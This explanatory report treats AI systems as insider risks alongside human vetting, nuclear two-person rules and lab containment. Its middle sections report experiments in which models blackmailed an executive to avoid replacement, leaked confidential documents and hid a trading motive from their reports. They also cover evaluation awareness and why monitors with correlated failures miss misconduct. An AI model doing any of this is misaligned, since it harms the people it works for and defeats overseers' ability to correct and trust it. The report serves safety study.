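Continuous vetting is the main measure for people already in positions of trust. Automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and agency-specific information. Staff must also update their questionnaire every five years and report certain changes in their lives, as well as worrying behaviour by others. Under the older system, investigators reinvestigated each person only every five to ten years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, is replacing those periodic reviews. It is led by a body of senior officials called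 the Performance Accountability Council. According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the agency that conducts most US vetting stopped offering periodic reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

The United Kingdom still reviews security clearances at long intervals, as Martin describes in *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The common Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, can run for seven years without one. Backlogs often lengthen both intervals. This is a serious weakness because a clean record on the day of the check does not show how someone will behave in the years that follow, and most known insiders become a threat after they have joined.

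Official records also miss much that matters, so employers use software to flag unusual activity on their networks and give staff confidential ways to report concerns. Some offer "aftercare", which means keeping in touch with vetted staff and helping them through debt, illness or divorce before an outsider can exploit it. Martin thinks colleagues and managers are often the best detectors of insider risk, and sometimes the only ones. But they must know what to look for and trust the people they report to, so he and Mercer count culture as a foundation.

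### Ana Montes

Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984, and the following year she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She became its senior analyst on Cuba, with access to the identities of American covert agents, and gave secrets to Havana for 16 years. She passed a polygraph test in 1994.

According to the FBI's history of the case, a colleague told a security official in 1996 that he thought Montes might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed his notes. Four years later he heard the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and remembered her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

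Montes spied out of conviction, not for money, so checks on her bank account would have revealed little. Continuous vetting might well have missed her too. The colleague's suspicion was correct, but the agency had no good way to decide whether it was worth pursuing on so little evidence.

### What the figures measure

A notorious case cannot show how often vetting fails, because nobody knows how many harmful insiders remain undiscovered or how many of the people vetting rejected would have done harm. Governments mostly publish figures on the speed and coverage of vetting instead.

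Those figures are poor in the United States, though some have improved. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that in early 2025 agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of first-time Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114. The Performance Accountability Council put the figure for high-risk posts at roughly 150 days by early 2026, about twice its new target of 75. The date for completing the reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

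Coverage is better. Defense One (2025) reported that the vetting agency had enrolled about four million clearance holders in continuous vetting, and GAO's *Federal Workforce* cites the council as saying that this covers everyone in national security posts. People in less sensitive jobs are joining more slowly, and by mid-2026 the system covered about 78 per cent of the people it is meant to cover.

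Greater coverage has produced more alerts. Czyz testified that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. With about four million people enrolled, that is roughly one alert for every 40 people each quarter. An alert may concern an arrest or a bad debt, and probably few involve espionage. Officials must still look into them, and this work helped raise the number of unfinished investigations from 101,000 to 121,000 in the quarter to June 2026. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

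It is harder to find out what happens to the alerts. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the vetting agency was collecting more information on how it handles and resolves them, after complaints from government contractors. Without such data, an outsider cannot tell whether 100,000 alerts a quarter mean the system is finding real problems or is overwhelmed by trivial alerts.

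Martin and Mercer call personnel security "an immature and somewhat neglected discipline" compared with cyber security, and say that limited evidence supports many of its methods. In his commentary for RUSI, Martin adds that some guides print long lists of warning signs that seem to be based on little more than guesswork. Personality research has linked narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism to a somewhat higher risk of harmful behaviour, but most people with these traits never betray anyone.

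### Why screening for spies mostly finds loyal staff

The rarity of traitors is a more basic difficulty, which better evidence would not remove. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a worked example. The council, which advised the US government on science, had reviewed the use of polygraphs to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses these to infer whether the person is lying.

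In the example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Examiners can make the test sensitive, so that it catches most spies, or lenient, so that few loyal people fail. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others.

| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
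| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

On the sensitive setting, investigators have to look into about 200 loyal employees for every spy. On the lenient setting they have far fewer cases, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. Passing on this setting lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 0.1 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

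The cause lies in the proportions. Let r be the share of spies in the workforce, s the chance that a spy fails, and f the chance that a loyal employee fails. The share of spies among those who fail is

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If one employee in 1,000 is a spy (r = 0.001), even a modest false-positive rate f means that most people who fail the test are loyal. On the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of spies (s = 0.8) but also flags about 16% of loyal employees (f ≈ 0.16). For spies to make up half of those who fail, f would have to fall to about 0.0008, a two-hundredth of its value, with s unchanged.

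Real polygraphs do worse than this. The review judged that the research doesn't justify an index as high as 0.90 for screening. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask about. Screening questions have to be vague, so a loyal employee may not be sure how to answer honestly. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

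The review acknowledged that polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt some confessions. But those effects depend on employees believing that the machine works, so a fake one might do as well. The greater danger, according to the review, was that officials might believe in the polygraph too and relax other precautions once someone had passed.

The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare traitors, whether it uses credit records, network logs or a psychologist's judgement. Doctors who screen for rare diseases deal with this by giving a more accurate second test to everyone who tests positive on the first. Security officers have no such test for disloyalty, so they have to rely on investigation, which is slow and can leave a loyal person under suspicion for months.

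### Treating an AI system as an insider

Martin and Mercer distinguish insiders by a harmful betrayal of trust, and observe that an AI system can fit this description as well as a person can. They compare people and AI systems on features that mattered in past insider cases. Six of these features are most relevant to control.

| Feature | Human insiders | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Some know that their acts are illicit; others blunder | Harm may follow from the design, from the instructions, or from behaviour nobody foresaw |
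| External influence | A foreign state or criminal group may recruit or coerce them | An attacker may manipulate or redirect them |
| Covertness | Capable insiders hide, so organisations underestimate how many there are | Their speed and strangeness may make them harder still to detect |
| Timing | Most turn after joining | A fault may be present at the start, or arrive with an update, new data or changed instructions |
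| Access | Tends to grow, as old permissions outlast old jobs | Often wide from the start, because employers want them to process a great deal of information |
| Accountability | Courts can punish them | Nobody has settled who should answer for the harm |

The analogy between human insiders and models is weakest on intent. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, a language model acting as a share trader received an inside tip, traded on it although it had information that management disapproved, and then concealed the reason in its report. A human who did this would be dishonest, but Martin and Mercer caution that the model may simply have produced likely text in pursuit of a goal, without anything like a human wish to deceive. The distinction does not change the employer's losses, but it does affect prediction, because investigators know something about why people betray their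 employers and very little about what causes such behaviour in models.

The pre-trust measures apply only loosely to AI. Martin and Mercer compare a CV to a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results. The developer writes the card, just as a candidate writes a CV, so a careful employer would want somebody else to check it. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. An employer could also look at where a model was developed and what data it was trained on, in place of a candidate's nationality and associates. None of these checks has a record of predicting betrayal, and Martin and Mercer concede that the same is true of many checks on people.

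In-trust measures fit AI agents better. An organisation can log what an agent does, look for unusual activity, and withdraw permissions the agent no longer needs. The need-to-know rule carries over almost unchanged, with the major advantage that nobody has to understand the agent's motives. But it conflicts with the commercial reason for using agents, which are most helpful when they have access to everything.

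### Are the two risks "functionally indistinguishable"?

In June 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger version of the comparison, arguing that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. The memorandum came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The argument is based on the official American definition, under which an insider has authorised access and uses it in a way that damages national security, "wittingly or unwittingly".

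Models used in government now meet the first part. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military has put them on classified networks, and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. For the second part, they rely mainly on experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They also mention occasional odd behaviour in ordinary use, and mistakes, which can expose secrets as fully as deliberate leaks.

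The claim is sound as far as damage goes, since a classified file does the same harm in the wrong hands whether an analyst or an AI agent sent it. But two threats that can do the same damage may need different safeguards, because the choice also depends on how likely the harm is, what warning would precede it and what would prevent it. Pistillo and colleagues do not show that people and models are alike in any of these respects. They also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a staged test will not necessarily do so in use.

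Their own recommendations depend on the differences between AI models and people. They recommend that agencies test each model adversarially in a copy of the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions promptly, and specify in advance what behaviour will lead to a model losing its access. Specifying this behaviour resembles the guidelines for human clearances, but the adversarial testing has no real counterpart in human vetting, since no employer could put an analyst through hundreds of staged temptations and erase her memory after each one.

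The memorandum also identifies a gap in the law. According to Pistillo and colleagues, most, but not all, American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", and so may not cover AI models. Software on military networks needs security authorisation before it can handle sensitive data, but that authorisation deals mainly with whether outsiders can break in, while insider programmes deal with what those already granted access might do. If no office is responsible for assessing that risk in AI agents, amending the definitions would be a simple improvement.

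### The blackmail experiment

Much of the concern about AI insiders goes back to one set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an extramarital affair.

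Many models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. When the new system would also have pursued a conflicting goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicitly instructing the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. In another scenario, models from every developer leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least some of the time.

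These rates cannot be read as forecasts, because the researchers deliberately left the model few options besides blackmail or accepting defeat. They also put the compromising email close to the news of the replacement, where it was hard to overlook. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. Martin and Mercer similarly describe an earlier blackmail test, which the press had reported that May, as contrived. They find it unsurprising that a model with survival-like objectives and no ethical way out behaves unethically. The experiment did establish that ordinary safety training, as of mid-2025, had not ruled out this conduct in models trained separately by several companies.

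Newer models do much better on the same test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail in it entirely. The models may have become more trustworthy in general, but there are other possible explanations. The scenario had been public for months, so they may have encountered it in training. Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very like the test lowered the blackmail rate but improved its behaviour less in unfamiliar situations. The models may also have learned to recognise when they are being tested.

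### Vetting a candidate that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The blackmail experiment included an early measurement of its effect. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real or a test, it used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

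Suppose for illustration that those two rates are stable, and that a model concludes in a share a of its trials that it is facing a test. The rate that evaluators measure is then

6.5% × a + 55.1% × (1 − a)

If the model recognises no tests, they measure 55.1 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, they measure about 11 per cent, although its conduct in situations it takes for real has not changed at all. Running the test another ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. (The two rates come from what the model wrote about its situation, and this may not be what caused its behaviour, so the calculation shows the direction of the error better than its size.)

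The problem grew with later models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, often said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Apollo Research concludes that evaluation awareness can undermine security assessments and that evaluators need deeper access to a model's internals.

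Candidates know when they are being vetted, so investigators give less weight to what they say in interviews and more to how they behaved when they weren't expecting one, which they learn about from former neighbours and old court files. The equivalent for AI is a record of conduct in real use, which a new model doesn't have. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or watch a model closely in low-stakes work before trusting it with higher-stakes work.

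Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception, which investigators cannot do with a human mind. This approach could fail as the polygraph has. The polygraph also measures internal responses that sometimes accompany lying, and a century of research has not made it reliable. Researchers studying a model have better conditions because they can repeat an experiment exactly, and they sometimes know the right answer because they planted the deception themselves. They still need to show that a method that catches planted deception will also catch deception that arises on its own.

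### Debts, families and copies

Some parts of personnel security depend on things an AI system lacks. A cleared employee can be deterred by the threat of losing a salary, a reputation and perhaps a family. Threats of punishment have little effect on a model, so Martin and Mercer would aim deterrence at outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate one. Aftercare also has no obvious counterpart. However, a model has no gambling debts and cannot fall in love with a foreign agent, so some of the most common ways of recruiting an insider would not work on it.

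The comparison changes more because AI agents can be copied. A workforce of 10,000 people with 10 spies also contains 9,990 loyal colleagues, any of whom may notice something, as one of Montes's colleagues did. If 10,000 agents are copies of one model, we can't count on a loyal majority, because the copies share the same flaws and may overlook the same things when they monitor one another. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's work, as colleagues do. This helps only to the extent that the models differ, and the blackmail results, in which models from rival companies behaved the same way, suggest that they may differ less than one would like.

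An agency could vet AI models more thoroughly than it vets people, because it has far fewer of them to investigate. The US government conducts around two million background investigations a year and cannot spend long on most of them. An agency that uses three models could spend months on each, though it would have to repeat at least part of the work after every update.

The clearest advantage of controlling AI systems rather than people is that they are easier to monitor. An employer can lawfully record everything an agent does at work, and the agent has no private life to intrude on. False alarms also do less harm. If a monitor with the accuracy of the polygraph's sensitive setting screened 10,000 actions by AI agents, 10 of them harmful, it would again stop 8 harmful actions and 1,598 innocent ones. The review found that many false alarms unacceptable when they fell on loyal employees with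 careers to lose. It may be quite reasonable to accept them when each one pauses a task that a reviewer can release after a few minutes.

But agents act far more often than people come up for vetting. At a million actions a day, the same error rate would stop about 160,000 harmless actions daily, too many for human staff to review carefully. The agency would have to use a much more accurate monitor, let software do most of the reviewing, or reserve the sensitive setting for the few actions that could do grave harm.

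## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons and airliners

Vetting can miss a few disloyal or unstable people. An office that handles secrets can survive that, but one nuclear weapon can destroy a city, so the United States adds two safeguards to the vetting of people who handle its nuclear weapons. The two-person rule stops any of them from acting alone, and coded locks called permissive action links stop even two people working together from arming a weapon without authorization.

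### The Personnel Reliability Program

The vetting is stricter than for an ordinary security clearance. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, requires a security clearance, a review of the candidate's medical and personnel records, a drug test, and an interview with a certifying official, who then judges whether the candidate is reliable. The strictest standard applies to people with both access and technical knowledge, such as submarine commanders and missile crews. Crane operators and armed guards, who have access without the knowledge, need a lower grade of certification, and clerks and cooks need none.

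Certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. If a doubt arises, the official can suspend someone for three months at a time, up to a year, without accusing them of anything. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) gives the example of a member who seems suicidal and is waiting for a mental health assessment. Permanent removal, called decertification, needs a second official's approval, but the first official's loss of confidence is sufficient grounds. The programme can work this way, unlike a criminal court, because it takes away an assignment and not a person's liberty.

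The most detailed public figures on removals cover 1975 to 1990 and come from the Pentagon's annual reports, which Abrams (1991) obtained for *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. The programme decertified 5,128 of its 119,625 members (4.3 per cent) in 1975 and 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9 per cent) in 1990. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals over the period, and Abrams attributes most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing that began in 1981.

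The figures do not support Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. They count people the programme caught over a year, some of them for a poor attitude, and nobody knows how many it missed. Removals from such programmes can also have little to do with danger. According to *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, which profiles a similar Energy Department scheme from 1992 to 2000, generally fewer than 5 per cent of each year's removals raised doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals resulted from retirements, late paperwork or changes to a job.

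Individual cases show more clearly how the programme can fail. The Bangor submarine base in Washington state had 1,024 certified staff and about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Between January 1989 and January 1990, a certified marine shot himself in a guard tower there, and two certified technicians from its submarines, whose jobs involved firing the missiles, committed murders. Recent reviews had found nothing wrong with any of them. The navy later learned that one of the technicians was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

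### Two keys and a code

The two-person rule is meant to guard against unreliable people who get through screening. It requires two authorised people to be present for any critical task, each of whom knows enough about it to notice a wrong step. Engineers can build the rule into the equipment. The launch switches for the Titan II missile, for example, were too far apart for one person to operate both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Abrams describes a stronger version for later land-based missiles, in which four officers in two separate underground capsules had to decide to launch, and the crew of any other capsule in the squadron could send a command to stop them.

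If one officer in 1,000 would take part in an unauthorised launch, and officers are paired at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two such people. This holds only if the two officers' failings are unrelated. One rule in the Pentagon's manual helps keep them unrelated. Commanders may give someone interim certification before a background investigation is complete, but may not pair two people who have only interim certification. A traitor whom the full investigation would have caught therefore always works with someone who has been through one.

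According to US Air Force doctrine, a permissive action link prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon until they enter an authorised code. The crew does not normally hold the code, so two conspirators, or thieves who steal the weapon, would still have to get it from someone else. When Abrams wrote, the US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles, and a captain and several officers acting together could physically have launched them. China apparently had no such locks either, but it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so a crew would have had to work for two hours before a launch.

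These controls have limits even when they work as designed. They restrain subordinates but not the US president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Abrams also warned that the controls would loosen in a crisis, when commanders might hand out codes early to avoid delay. At the time, the Pentagon described the reliability programme as a peacetime measure that might be impractical in war.

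### Four checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber that was supposed to be moving unarmed missiles flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear cruise missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups should have checked the payload before take-off. The last to check was an officer in the bomber's crew, who inspected only one of the two pylons that held the missiles, the one with the unarmed missiles. The nuclear weapons sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew arrived to unload them and discovered the mistake.

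The Minot case shows that four checks required on paper can provide no protection in practice. If each check had independently missed one error in a hundred, only one error in a hundred million would have got past all four. The actual chance was plainly far higher, because the same base had let several of its checks lapse together. Nobody at Minot intended harm, so the case does not test how well the rules stop a traitor.

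The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. In a review three and a half years later, the board recommended fewer inspections of nuclear bomber and missile units, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*.

### When more guards mean less security

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan had already explained why extra checks can help less than expected. He warned against the most tempting response to the September 11 attacks, putting more guards around nuclear sites, and identified three ways it could backfire.

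Additional guards may share a weakness with the existing ones. If they all rely on one radio network, an attacker can defeat them all by jamming it. Every guard is also a possible insider. If one guard in 1,000 would help thieves, a force of five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a person, and a force of fifty nearly 5 per cent. Whether extra guards improve security depends on their access. A new guard under a two-person rule can do nothing without a partner, but a new guard with his own set of keys is one more person who could open the door alone.

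Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they think somebody else will catch the mistake. This plausibly explains what happened at Minot. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take greater risks. For example, managers who have doubled a plant's guard force may postpone repairs to its fence.

Direct evidence for these effects is thin. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is in real guard forces. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews suggesting that larger forces had harmful side effects at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But he points out that Sagan's arguments show only that the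 size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan accepts this.

### Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks of 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit for a short break on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 144 passengers and six crew died. The door, designed to keep attackers out of the cockpit, had prevented the captain from getting back in to stop an attacker who was already inside.

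American rules already required that when a pilot left the cockpit, another qualified crew member lock the door and stay inside until the pilot returned (AIN, 2015). Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), a temporary recommendation that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. On most flights the second person would be a flight attendant.

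The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measure did not rest on a thorough assessment of threats and risks, and that such a crash was extremely rare. EASA surveyed the industry between January and March 2016. Pilots sent 86 per cent of the replies, so the agency also analysed a more balanced group of 268 respondents. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), 165 of them did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, and 81 did. Critics most often said that it harmed security, because opening the door more often and admitting more people gives an attacker more opportunities, and cabin crew go through less screening than pilots. The most popular alternative was better medical and psychological care for aircrew. EASA cautioned that the sample might not be representative.

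In July 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Several airlines dropped the rule. Airline Suppliers, a trade website, reported that some feared a flight attendant in the cockpit was a greater danger than a pilot alone.

*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, published by EASA in May 2026, reverses the agency's position and again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, though airlines may do otherwise if they can demonstrate equivalent safety. EASA's main reason this time is that a lone pilot may fall ill. It lists four serious events since 2012 that involved a lone pilot, including Germanwings and a 2024 Lufthansa flight. It also cites experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines, where it found no new risks that outweighed the danger of a pilot being locked out.

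The revised advice gives the second person a fairly modest job. A flight attendant with a year's experience needs to operate the door so the captain can get back in, keep out of the pilot's way and raise the alarm. She does not have to judge whether the pilot is flying correctly, and she may not sit in a pilot's seat. A missile officer, by contrast, has to understand the task well enough to spot a wrong step.

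### How much a second checker adds

A short formula shows how much common-cause failure reduces the value of a second check. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a harmful act with probability p, and that a share b of those misses comes from causes common to both. Each checker then has a probability of (1 − b)p of failing for reasons of its own. Both fail if the common cause occurs or if each fails separately, so the probability that both miss the act is approximately

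(1 − b)²p² + bp

With p at 0.01, a single checker misses 1 per cent of harmful acts. A second one changes this as follows.

| Share of failures in common (b) | Both checkers miss | Improvement on one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 1.1 times |

Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. When b is 0.1, adding a third checker with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. Adding more similar checkers cannot bring the rate below bp. To lower bp, the organisation must make the checkers better or more different from one another.

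The formula also treats harmful acts as random, but an attacker who discovers the shared weakness can make both checkers fail every time.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Developers already use one AI model to check another's work, because a model can read thousands of actions in the time a person takes to read a few. When the checker is a copy of the model it checks, b could be close to 1. A model from another company should do better, but it may have been trained on much of the same internet text. Researchers have begun to measure how much different models' errors overlap, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

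*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of these, although their makers had disclosed no direct relationship between them. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, which could cancel much of the benefit of their accuracy. In the formula, if p halves from 1 to 0.5 per cent while b doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the joint failure rate falls only from 0.108 to 0.102 per cent.

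*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, suggests that the problem persists. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Every model was wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions. With independent errors, all 15 would have missed the same question only about once in 33,000 questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

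The vote is a poor analogue of a two-person rule, however, because either missile officer can stop a launch by refusing to turn a key. If the best model was one of the 15, at least one other model had the right answer on about five-sixths of the questions it missed. An organisation that stopped to investigate any disagreement would have had a warning in all of those cases. It would also have had many false alarms, because the weaker models would often have disagreed with a correct answer.

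Agreement on a wrong answer differs from b, which counts every case where both checkers fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to b. It takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. If p is small and shared failures always produce the same answer, this share equals b / (2 − b), so a share of one third would correspond to a b of one half.

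Confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six wrong, and where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and a flawed question could also lead every model to the same answer and cause it to be marked wrong.

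None of these studies tested whether one model notices another leaking a file or sabotaging a program. Spotting misconduct may be easier than answering a hard legal question, or harder if the first model tries to hide it. The tests also measure unintentional mistakes, whereas two models might cooperate. That possibility became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the same attack. For now, to measure b for its own monitor, an organisation would have to plant harmful actions and count how many get past both models.

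### A human as the second checker

People differ from language models much more than models differ from one another, so a human reviewer should have a low b. But reviewers tend to defer to a system that is usually right. Suppose a reviewer approves nine requests in ten because the monitoring model has marked them safe, and examines only the tenth. In those nine cases he misses whatever the model missed, so b is at least about 0.9, however skilled he is. This is similar to Sagan's social shirking, except that the reviewer relies on software instead of another guard.

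The speed of AI agents makes it hard for human reviewers not to defer to them. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can examine 240 in an eight-hour day, while a group of agents may take that many actions in seconds. If every action needed human approval, either requests would pile up or reviewers would get into the habit of clicking "approve". Nuclear forces avoid this problem because the acts that need two people are rare, and crews expect to spend time on them.

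The two-person rule is therefore a better model for a few critical steps than for supervising everyday work. It suits acts that are rare, hard to reverse and able to do great harm, such as copying a frontier model's weights out of secure storage, switching off the system that monitors agents, or giving an agent control of dangerous equipment. Delaying any of these by an hour matters little. Requiring two people to authorise access to weights would also protect against theft by humans, the use for which the rule has the longest record.

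Two engineers on the same team, who share a deadline and a manager, are less independent than an engineer and a security officer who answer to different people. The Pentagon's ban on pairing two people with interim certification for nuclear work suggests that a newly released AI model should not be the only check on another newly released model. Just as the two-person rule does not bind a president, joint approval inside a company offers little protection if its leaders can change the rule or order both approvers to agree.

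A company could also copy permissive action links, the locks on nuclear warheads, by encrypting a model's weights and splitting the key between two people so that neither can decrypt them alone. This would protect the stored file, but a copy that had already been decrypted would run on any suitable computer. A warhead's lock, by contrast, stays on the weapon if a thief takes it.

Governments might want rivals to adopt such locks too, since a stolen or runaway model could harm other countries. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, considers "Permissive Action Links for AI" in light of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety ideas are fairly easy to share, but that sharing complex devices requires close technical cooperation, in which each side risks revealing sensitive information about its systems.

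## High-containment laboratories and the containment of AI systems

Locks and two-person rules control who may use a dangerous object, but they work less well on something that can leave by itself, such as a virus on a laboratory worker's breath. Laboratories that handle such material depend on containment, the physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a hazard inside a defined space. AI developers also use the word for sandboxes, the isolated computers in which they train and test agents.

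### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories follow a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), now in its sixth edition. The manual describes four biosafety levels (BSLs), each of which adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical agents | What the level adds |
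|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Handwashing and basic good practice at an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Restricted access, specific training, and ventilated cabinets for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can kill when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
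| BSL-4 | Exotic and often fatal agents, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated building or zone, filtered exhaust and treatment of all waste |

The trade magazine Lab Manager describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment. The same organism may therefore need different levels depending on what staff do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. Growing litres of a bacterium, for example, is riskier than testing a swab for it. The laboratory's director and its institution's biosafety committee normally make the assessment. The manual is only guidance, although funders and some regulations make parts of it binding.

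The scheme grew out of an older booklet that sorted microbes into four hazard classes, according to the fourth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. That edition also cites the microbiologist Robert Pike, who concluded in 1979 that the knowledge and equipment to prevent most laboratory infections already existed. Pike had collected 3,921 such infections by 1976. Fewer than a fifth followed a known accident, so most of the victims had apparently not noticed any mistake. This is a good reason to rely on airflow and cabinets, which protect people who don't know that anything has gone wrong.

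### The select agent rules

The United States adds binding rules for the most dangerous organisms and toxins, which American law calls select agents. In 1995 a man with no legitimate need for plague bacteria obtained some by mail order. Congress regulated transfers of these agents the following year and extended the rules to possession in 2002.

A laboratory must register with the government, name an official responsible for compliance, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. Everyone who needs access must pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks for legal bars such as a serious criminal record or links to terrorism. For agents in the top tier, which include anthrax and Ebola, the employer must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep monitoring them.

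In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active personal risk assessments and refused access to 18 people. As with other vetting, the number of refusals does not show how many dangerous people passed.

A 2015 internal review, CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, described the enforcement options as limited and hard to scale to the range of problems that inspectors found. It recommended a pilot scheme to grade those problems. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* now runs from low-risk findings to those that can stop a laboratory's work immediately.

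### What has escaped

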